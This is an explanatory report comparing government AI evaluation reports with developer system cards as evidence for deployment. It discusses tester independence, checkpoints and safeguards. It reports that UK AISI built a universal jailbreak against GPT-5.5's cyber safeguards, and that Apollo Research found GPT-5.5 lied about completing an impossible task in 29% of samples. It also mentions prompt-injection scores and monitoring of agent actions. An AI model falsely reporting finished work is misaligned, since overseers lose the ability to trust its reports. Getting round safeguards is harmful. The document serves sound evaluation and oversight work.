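# Government evaluation reports and developer system cards as evidence for deploying AI models

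## The two kinds of document and the decisions they inform

Government evaluation reports and developer system cards are the two main kinds of published evidence about an AI model's capabilities and safety. The model's developer writes the system card and publishes it at or near release. A state testing body writes the evaluation report, based on tests its own staff ran. The best known of these bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither document is a certificate, so anyone deciding whether to release, permit or buy a model must judge what the evidence supports.

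Suppose a software company was deciding in the spring of 2026 whether to let an AI agent based on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, work inside its code and shared files. An agent is a model that uses software tools to run commands and edit files over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports several relevant scores. On a test of avoiding accidental data destruction, the model scored 0.90, against 0.86 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. A harder test required the agent to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's changes alone, and the model scored only 0.57 for preserving the user's work. A company with poor backups might reject the model for that reason alone. For resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), it scored 0.963, slightly worse than GPT-5.4's 0.998.

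The company would also look for a government report, which would probably cover other matters. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is about whether a model made by Anthropic can break into computer networks. The main test used a cyber range, or simulated network, called "The Last Ones", on which the model attempts a 32-step attack that UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A government needs to know this, as does any company that expects to be attacked, but the result has little bearing on whether an agent will delete a colleague's afternoon of work.

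### From model card to system card

The system card descends from a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers attach this one- to two-page record to every trained model they release. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and nothing in the documentation of such products would have warned a buyer. To expose such failures, Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. They also wanted developers to list uses for which the model was unsuitable, an idea taken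 from warning labels on food and toys. The intended readers included organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people the model might affect.

The two worked examples in that paper were single-purpose models, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. A general-purpose language model can do many things, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, so the cards came to cover more. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) kept the old name but already covered safety, societal impacts and the catastrophic risk assessments the company had promised in its safety policy. The GPT-5.5 card runs to more than forty pages. It covers both the model and the system around it, including filters, account monitoring and identity checks for security professionals, so "system card" is the better term.

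Intended use was the second section of the original model card design, but OpenAI's system card covers it only in a short paragraph of the introduction and a footnote on usage policies. Bias was the reason for inventing the model card, yet the system card includes only one evaluation of it. This matters to buyers because the older format started with whether a model suits their purpose, while the newer one gives much of its space to whether the model could help someone cause serious harm.

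### The government testing bodies

Government testing began in 2023, the year of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. By February 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had started pre-deployment testing (testing models before their public release). It published its first results that May. According to its *Fourth progress report*, they concerned models that were already public. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) also dates from 2023 and is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

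In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the first time they had shared results from parallel tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards, with three other models for comparison. The new model solved 32.5% of US AISI's 40 cybersecurity challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. It solved 36% of UK AISI's "apprentice" level tasks, while the best comparison model solved 29%. The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. UK AISI withheld its biology results.

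The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has more than forty pages of methods and findings. A month later, the two institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

After that the two programmes diverged. The UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, published an overview of two years of testing that December, and in 2026 was writing reports on individual models such as Mythos Preview. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. CAISI then turned to Chinese models in its public reports. NIST announced an evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, and CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November.

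The American body has since become harder to follow. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. It has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its evaluation reports use the name CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, overstates the change when it describes the center as having stopped publishing its research. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out in July, and NIST also lists a joint UK-US assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a report on GLM-5.3, a model that appeared in August. All three models are Chinese, so the pause, if it still holds, seems to apply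 to American ones. A buyer of an American model may therefore not find a recent US government report about it.

### Three reporting arrangements

"The government tested this model" can mean several things for the reader, depending on who wrote the account of the test.

Most often, the developer tests its own model and reports the results without government involvement. Such results make up most of any system card. OpenAI, for example, designed 15 simulated network attacks and tested GPT-5.5 on them. It counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, and the model passed 14 of the 15.

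Alternatively, a government body runs the test and the developer summarises the result in its card. These summaries vary in detail. OpenAI gives CAISI's biology testing of GPT-5.5 two short paragraphs, with no scores or list of tasks. It reports that the testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of the older GPT-5 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI's account of UK AISI's work is fuller, with success rates and error margins. UK AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these unfavourable details, but readers are still learning of a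 government's findings from the company whose product it tested.

The government body may also publish its own report, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview. The most useful passage for a decision-maker explains the limits of the tests. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A published report can also help readers identify the tests and results mentioned in a developer's summary. OpenAI describes an unnamed UK AISI range with 32 steps that would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, against a record of 3 in 10. These details fit the range called The Last Ones and Mythos Preview's result on it.

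A developer's system card and a government report can give very different impressions of the same round of testing. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* states that the US and UK institutes jointly tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, which sounds reassuring on its own. Four weeks after the release, US AISI and UK AISI reported that publicly available jailbreaks had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. A reader would not have guessed this just from knowing that the testing took place. The institutes added that the result was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, so the weakness was not specific to Anthropic's model.

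Private evaluators also test models. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, assessed the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risk, tested GPT-5.5, as did the security firm Irregular and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by models. These groups have no public authority. Their findings often reach the public through the developer's card, and a reader should treat those findings much like a summarised government test, because an outsider ran the test but the developer reported it. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The company considering a coding agent would want to know that, perhaps more than any result from a cyber range.

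### Three decisions and what each requires

A document that is nearly sufficient for one decision can be nearly useless for another. Developers, states and buyers all need some idea of what a model can do, how well its safeguards against misuse hold, and how it behaves in its intended use, but they act on behalf of different people.

| Decision | What the model can do | How well its safeguards hold | How it behaves in the intended use |
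|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releasing a model | Does it cross a danger threshold that the developer has set? | Will misuse stay difficult once the public has access? | Does it fail users often enough to justify more work? |
| A state permitting or restricting it | Does it give attackers or rival states something they lacked? | Can a determined group get past them or remove them? | Is it fit for public services and other sensitive settings? |
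| A buyer adopting it | Can it do the job, and at what cost? | Can outsiders turn it against the buyer? | Will it delete, leak, invent or overstep in the buyer's own systems? |

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.5 shows the kind of decision a developer makes. Its safety framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for cyber capability, and the company placed the model at High. It ruled out Critical partly because the model had failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity against widely used, hardened software. An internal safety group then judged that the safeguards for a High model were sufficient. None of this reasoning depended on how well the model works with others in a shared code repository.

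States use test results for a wider range of purposes. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists several purposes for UK AISI's findings, including policy decisions, work with national security partners and helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, so a poor result in CAISI's tests does not by itself block a release. A state may also want comparisons that no single customer would ask for, such as CAISI's May 2026 estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

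Buyers depend most on the table's last column, where government reports offer them the least. The reports still contain some useful incidental information, such as the DeepSeek report's cost comparison, in which the Chinese model was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 tests. Governments also buy AI, and NIST records an agreement under which CAISI supports AI evaluation during federal procurement.

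### Terms common to both documents

A **checkpoint** is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Evaluators who test before release often receive a different checkpoint from the one the public later gets, and one product name can cover more than one checkpoint. When UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, the model solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never solved a second range, Cooling Tower. In May, a newer checkpoint under the same name solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small sample, but someone relying on the April figures would have underestimated the model within about a month.

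**Safeguards** against misuse exist at two levels. Model-level safeguards are behaviors that the developer trains into the model, above all refusing harmful requests. System-level safeguards are added around the model. For cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that sends conversations about cybersecurity to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. In OpenAI's biological tests, expert attackers got the model itself to fail, but the system-level classifier caught the important cases. A test of the model alone would have shown weaker protection than a test of the product, and the model-only result is the relevant one for a buyer who gets the model without the surrounding filters.

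Anyone can download the parameters of an **open-weight model** (the "weights", the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it. Government bodies can therefore test the released model without special access from the developer, as CAISI did when it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers. But whoever runs the model also controls the system around it. NIST (2026) notes in discussing GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. A state's decision on whether to restrict such a model therefore depends mostly on what the model can do.

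A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. **Contamination** occurs when the tasks or their answers end up in a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorization. Evaluators guard against it with held-out benchmarks, whose questions they keep private. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, and 16 points behind on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not released. The wider gap on PortBench could be due to contamination of the public test or to differences in the kinds of work the two benchmarks involve.

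### The order of the checks

The order of checks on these documents matters because an early failure can make later checks pointless. For example, the error margin on a score doesn't matter if the score belongs to another version of the model. The company with the coding agent would make its checks in the following order.

1. Who ran each test, on what terms of access, and what did they stand to gain or lose from the result?
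2. Is the tested model, with its safeguards and settings, the one that the company will actually run?
3. What does each score measure, over how many attempts, and how large is the uncertainty?
4. Where a government body and the developer have tested the same ability, do they agree, and if not, what explains the gap?
5. What did neither of them test or publish that the decision depends on?

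## Who ran the test, on what terms and with what interests

A published finding about a model depends on who designed the tasks, ran the model, interpreted the results and wrote the public account. When a system card mentions a government body, the reader has to work out how much of this work that body did. For instance, UK AISI devised the jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI supplied the malicious queries and wrote the account of the test.

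### What OpenAI reports about CAISI's tests

The GPT-5.5 card contains two short passages on CAISI, one about biology and one about cyber. For each subject, OpenAI gave CAISI two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer requests. In biology, CAISI and other parts of the US government, which OpenAI does not name, examined whether the models could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. This test produced the finding of no "broad increase" over GPT-5.

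In the cyber tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher than earlier GPT models on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities and on capture-the-flag challenges, where the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Security experts also probed the model by hand, switching to the checkpoint with fewer refusals whenever the launch version refused. They found it marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model, at discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them and choosing targets.

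A reader can check almost none of this. The cyber passage, like the biology one, has no scores or task list, and OpenAI gives no dates or number of experts for either test. The word "broad" leaves room for a large increase in some narrow area. Both findings are also relative to already capable models, so a small increase does not mean that GPT-5.5 has low capability. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High for biological and chemical risk and applies the corresponding safeguards. Neither the biology comparison nor the expert probing used GPT-5.4, the model's immediate predecessor, as the baseline.

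Other results in the card offer a partial check on the word "marginal". Irregular, the private security firm, tested the model on 11 long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 solved 7 and GPT-5.4 solved 5, with average success rates of 26% and 9%. Irregular and CAISI used different tasks and baselines, so both may be right, but someone who read only the CAISI passage would be less worried about the model.

The detail may be missing because CAISI or its partners wanted to keep the contents of a national security test confidential, as UK AISI did when it withheld its biology results in 2024. Whatever the reason, an official or buyer who cites the finding in a memo should write "OpenAI reports that CAISI found", because OpenAI chose the wording and what to include.

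OpenAI's account of UK AISI's cyber tests is much easier to follow up. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time on a single attempt, give or take 15.9 points. OpenAI also gives the budget for each attempt, which was 50 million tokens (small chunks of text) for ordinary tasks and 100 million for the cyber ranges. UK AISI's own published figures are slightly different. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute put the model's average on expert tasks at 71.4%, and the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, where OpenAI had reported 1 of 10. Both accounts give GPT-5.4 the same 52.4%, so they probably use the same measure. The gap is well inside the margin of error, and extra runs or a newer checkpoint could explain it. UK AISI's figures are the better ones to cite, since the institute ran the test.

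### Corrections after publication

Developers also revise their cards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and issued a list of corrections the next day. It corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that assessed the model's welfare (whether the model might have interests that matter morally), to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview.

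For a day, readers had an account of an outside group's findings that did not match the group's current report. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting this quickly and publicly. The error probably arose only because two organisations were revising their documents at the same time, and the same thing could happen to a summary of a government test.

In June Anthropic again revised a card after publication. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it added a note that CAIS had contributed to a virology evaluation, which readers of the first version might have taken for Anthropic's work alone. OpenAI now lists a change log first in the table of contents, as in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anyone relying on a card should record the date of the version they read and check the log again before deciding.

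### Outside tests in more recent cards

Some recent cards devote more space to government testing. In the GPT-5.5 card, UK AISI's work appeared only under cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also has sections on the institute's tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (whether people can tell what the model is doing by reading its reasoning). In the GPT-6.2 card of 17 November, OpenAI separates the evaluations that informed its risk levels from "additional informational assessments". This distinction is worth checking for any outside test, since a company can report a government's result without giving it any weight in the release decision.

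Anthropic has tended to include outside results in its own conclusions. The company writes in the introduction to the Mythos Preview card that it gave the model to outside groups, including unnamed "government organizations", for testing on cyber, loss of control, weapons and manipulation, and that it took the results into account in its overall risk assessment. A reader cannot separate the government's evidence from the company's judgement in that passage. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research is low. That description does not show whether METR's test was demanding enough to reveal a higher risk.

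It helps more when testers publish their own reports, as the UK AI Security Institute did for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's system card. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a new cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The institute states that it had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public product. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published its own account of the model a day after the institute did, so a company that signed a contract on release day would have had neither report.

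### Who sets the terms of a test

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow related research and evaluations before and after public release. They remain voluntary, so CAISI can test a closed model before release only if the company provides it. UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation in the same way.

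The developer supplies the checkpoint that testers evaluate. OpenAI writes that it gave CAISI and UK AISI a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, and "representative" is the company's own description. The developer also largely controls how long testers have, since it decides when to grant access and when to release the model.

OpenAI gives no dates for the government tests of GPT-5.5, but SecureBio's testing dates give some idea of the timetable. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before the date on the card. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives a fuller chronology for the later model. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first had access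 and four days after it delivered the final report.

SecureBio also says it kept control of its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. It received several configurations, including one without any biological safeguards. With system-level filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA synthesis screening, the checks that suppliers run on orders for genetic material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided a version that refused all of them. Because the testing took place before release, OpenAI could address the weakness before it reached the public.

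It is harder to establish whether developers may review or redact a government body's findings before publication. Axios does not report any such right in the CAISI agreements, or any promise that CAISI may publish without the company's consent. Readers should check whether each government report says if the developer saw a draft and what changed as a result. If a report doesn't say, readers should not assume either that the company had a veto or that it had no say.

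### Permission and independence

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat the tests, and be able to keep working over time. An evaluator can meet one condition and fail another, for example by publishing freely while relying on access that someone else can withdraw.

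Adan and colleagues applied a framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The framework separates control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. In the African cases, evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources never had more than partial independence. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

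CAISI and UK AISI are much better placed than most of the groups in that study because they have their own staff and public funding and build their own tests. But they too depend on developers for access to closed models. Open-weight models remove that dependence. The first four questions in the table follow the framework's questions about independence, and the fifth is about what a tester gives up by waiting for the public release.

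| Question | Closed model, tested before release | Open-weight model, tested after release |
|---|---|---|
| Can the tester choose the model without the developer's approval? | No | Yes |
| Can it publish without restriction by the developer? | It depends on the agreement | Yes |
| Can it keep testing later versions? | Only while the developer cooperates | Only while the developer keeps releasing weights |
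| Can it attack the model without risking its access? | The developer could withhold the next model | Yes, for any version it has downloaded |
| Can its findings change the model before the public gets it? | Yes | No |

Developers have less influence over CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models than over its tests of American closed models, but the US government, which CAISI is part of, could influence either.

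### What developers stand to gain and lose

A developer wants to sell its model and usually wants to release it before a competitor does. It also chooses which of its own tests to run and publish, and in how much detail. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, some of which depended on internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. When Simula published the analysis, outsiders could not use the models because a US export control directive had barred foreign nationals from them and Anthropic had responded by shutting them down for every user.

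The company that trained a model knows it best. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its system card appeared, so they could report problems that came up in ordinary work. An outside tester with three weeks and a fixed set of tasks would struggle to collect that kind of evidence. A company also has a reason to get the facts right, because false statements about a product can expose it to claims from customers, regulators and investors. But it can still choose favourable facts and describe them vaguely.

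Admissions against a company's interest carry extra weight. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. A company seeking only good publicity would be unlikely to disclose that. Admissions about dangerous capabilities call for more caution, because a statement that a model can break into well-defended networks is both a warning and an advertisement for the model. Admissions that a model lies about finished work or loses its users' files have no such promotional value.

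### What governments stand to gain and lose

A government testing body's main advantage over the developer is that it does not sell the model. But its officials have other interests, and the first DeepSeek report shows how these can affect how a result reaches the public. The report compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, after the Trump administration ordered NIST to make the comparison, according to MeriTalk. The best American model led by 20% in solving tasks. DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions intended to hijack them, and cost 35% more on average than a comparable American model.

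Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff were much more cautious. They called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in how they were measured, and wrote that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model". Someone who read only the Secretary's statement would have missed these qualifications, just as someone who reads only a system card can miss those in an outside tester's report.

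Political interests can also influence a test through the choice of models and questions. The comparison left out xAI's Grok, an American model that has generated misinformation and hateful language, according to MeriTalk. The omission mattered because one of the headline findings was that DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models. The omission does not make the measurements wrong, but they cover only four American models, so Lutnick's claim about American AI in general went further than the evidence.

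There is also evidence of CAISI's professional independence. CAISI later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most tests, a result that someone promoting American AI would be unlikely to want.

The center's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in the spring of 2026 and was out after four days, according to Axios. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. ABC News reports that the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Better funding would improve the tests, but it is a little awkward for the center to have a company it tests lobbying on its behalf.

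In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others argue that a closer connection to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, but neither account includes a case of someone changing a finding. The worry is therefore about the arrangement, and it applies more to the center's recent silence on American models than to numbers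 it has already published.

### The request to test in the United States first

National rivalry also affected allies' access to models. City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 25 September 2026) reports that Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official said that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

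Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The company said access was initially for US organisations only and that it was working with the government to widen it. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed that the institute had not received the model, but said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute relies on those relationships and has little to gain from complaining in public, so his calm tone is weak evidence that not having the model was unimportant.

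The request may not fully explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet UK AISI was able to test it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. eWeek also reports that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident that the company blamed partly on security control failures and partly on the model's behaviour. Either circumstance, or both, could have contributed to the decision.

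A government has a reasonable security argument for asking to test first. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the government will want to fix its own systems before more people have access. But if outside testers get about three weeks before a release, as SecureBio did, a second government that has to wait for the first to finish may have no time to test before deployment, even though no one has forbidden it.

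The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the British government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. If there is no UK report on a model from the period of the ban, the institute may never have had the chance to test it, so the lack of a report is not evidence of whether the model was safe.

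### Methods that others can repeat

Neither governments nor developers can prove that their interests had no effect on their results, but both can publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests. OpenAI does this fairly well for some of its tests. For CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications, OpenAI states that it used version 1.0, made three attempts at each challenge, hid the applications' source code from the model and ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. Another laboratory could repeat most of that and see whether the six missing challenges mattered. But VulnLMP, OpenAI's most open-ended cyber evaluation, is internal. OpenAI also used it as evidence for rating GPT-5.5 below the Critical level, so the public has to trust the company about a result that affected the release.

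Government tests vary in the same way. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, any well-equipped laboratory can rerun CAISI's comparisons on public benchmarks and challenge the figures, but it cannot rerun those on PortBench, which is unreleased. Keeping questions private makes it harder to fake a high score, but it also makes an unfair test harder to detect. When the questions are private, the most useful things a testing body can publish are sample tasks, the scoring rules, the number of attempts and the results for several models from different countries, so that outsiders can at least see whether it treated the models alike.

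## Whether the tested model is the one being deployed

A test result applies to the system the tester ran: a specific checkpoint, its active safeguards, the servers it ran on, and its tools and settings. The company considering GPT-5.5 for its coding agent may run a system that differs in all four respects. Some differences make the tested system look more capable than the deployed one and others make it look less capable, so readers should work out which way the differences point before they discount a result.

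| What can differ | Usual effect on the result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An early checkpoint tends to understate ability; its refusals may be weaker or stronger than the released model's | The passages on outside evaluators in a system card; the account of access in a government report |
| Safeguards | With them off, the result overstates what an ordinary user can get; with them on, refusals can hide ability | The same passages, and any section on safeguards |
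| Hosting and precision | A compressed copy may score lower; a vendor's service may have filters that the test lacked | The appendix on set-up; the introduction of a system card |
| Tools and settings | Small budgets and simple tools understate ability; extra computing or a well-chosen prompt raises scores | Benchmark descriptions and the notes beneath results |

### Checkpoints

OpenAI says that CAISI and UK AISI tested a "representative launch checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, Apollo Research tested a representative checkpoint of the final model, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints. OpenAI states outright that the tested versions "differ slightly from the deployed model" only in SecureBio's case, and it does not explain how they differ. SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model and report any differences as needed.

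Until a reader has seen those repeat results, SecureBio's findings about what the model knows are safer to rely on than its findings about how the checkpoints handled risky requests. The later checkpoint beat every human expert score on SecureBio's written tests of biological knowledge. A model is unlikely to lose much knowledge in the last days before release, but its refusals are easier to change.

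A model's abilities can also improve while its name stays the same. UK AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones as an earlier one, and that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do. A buyer should therefore record the model's exact version and date in a contract, as well as its name.

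When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones in a system card, it uses scores from the older models' latest versions, so GPT-5.4's score in the GPT-5.5 card may not match the score in GPT-5.4's own card. The difference between two models' scores is therefore more reliable when both scores come from the same card.

### Safeguards on or off

Testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for inability. Refusals can lower a score a lot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability probably lies between 63.33% and 90%, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong.

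SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off, but the model still had its trained refusals. On one agentic test, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. CAISI and UK AISI could avoid this problem in their cyber tests because OpenAI also gave them a checkpoint with reduced refusals. Results from that checkpoint better indicate what a determined attacker might get from the model than what an ordinary subscriber would. OpenAI does not state which of the two checkpoints produced UK AISI's scores.

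The deployed safeguards also vary by customer. Security professionals who pass OpenAI's identity checks can get a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer cyber restrictions. For GPT-6 Astra, the protection depends partly on which programming interface a customer uses. OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. This monitoring does not cover the Chat Completions interface, and in the newer Responses interface some kinds of request can trigger an alert but not an automatic pause. A company that uses Chat Completions, or whose software makes those kinds of request, would have less protection than the system card's general description suggests.

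### The UK test of GPT-5.5's safeguards

A test of safeguards describes the deployed product only if the testers have a working version of the final configuration. According to OpenAI, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked even in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI says it then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem.

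OpenAI also describes separate campaigns by outside red-teamers, experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It reports that the launch configuration blocked all "verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". OpenAI doesn't say that these include UK AISI's jailbreak, and it reports the institute's test under a separate heading.

UK AISI's result is evidence that, before the updates, experts could defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in less than a working day. OpenAI supplied the queries, so it can hardly argue that they fell outside its own policy. But the result does not show whether the released product had the same weakness or how long a less skilled attacker would have needed.

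OpenAI's sentence about the red-teaming campaigns is evidence that certain known attacks no longer worked at launch. This is useful because it means OpenAI checked its repairs on the configuration it released. The sentence is weak evidence about attacks that nobody had found, or that the testers had found but not verified or not rated as severe. Variations of a blocked attack may also still work.

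Neither statement supports the claim that a government body confirmed GPT-5.5's safeguards at launch. An official or buyer who needs that confirmation should ask OpenAI whether UK AISI has since repeated the test on the public configuration.

After release, OpenAI also invited selected researchers to search for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, in return for a bounty. This tests the system that the public uses, but only after the public has started using it.

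### How CAISI configured its tests of GLM-5.2

This problem was harder for CAISI in its July report on GLM-5.2, because it was comparing a Chinese open-weight model with closed American ones. To measure capability, it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. To measure safeguards and security, it ran GPT-5.5 and several Opus models as available to the public, with those safeguards on.

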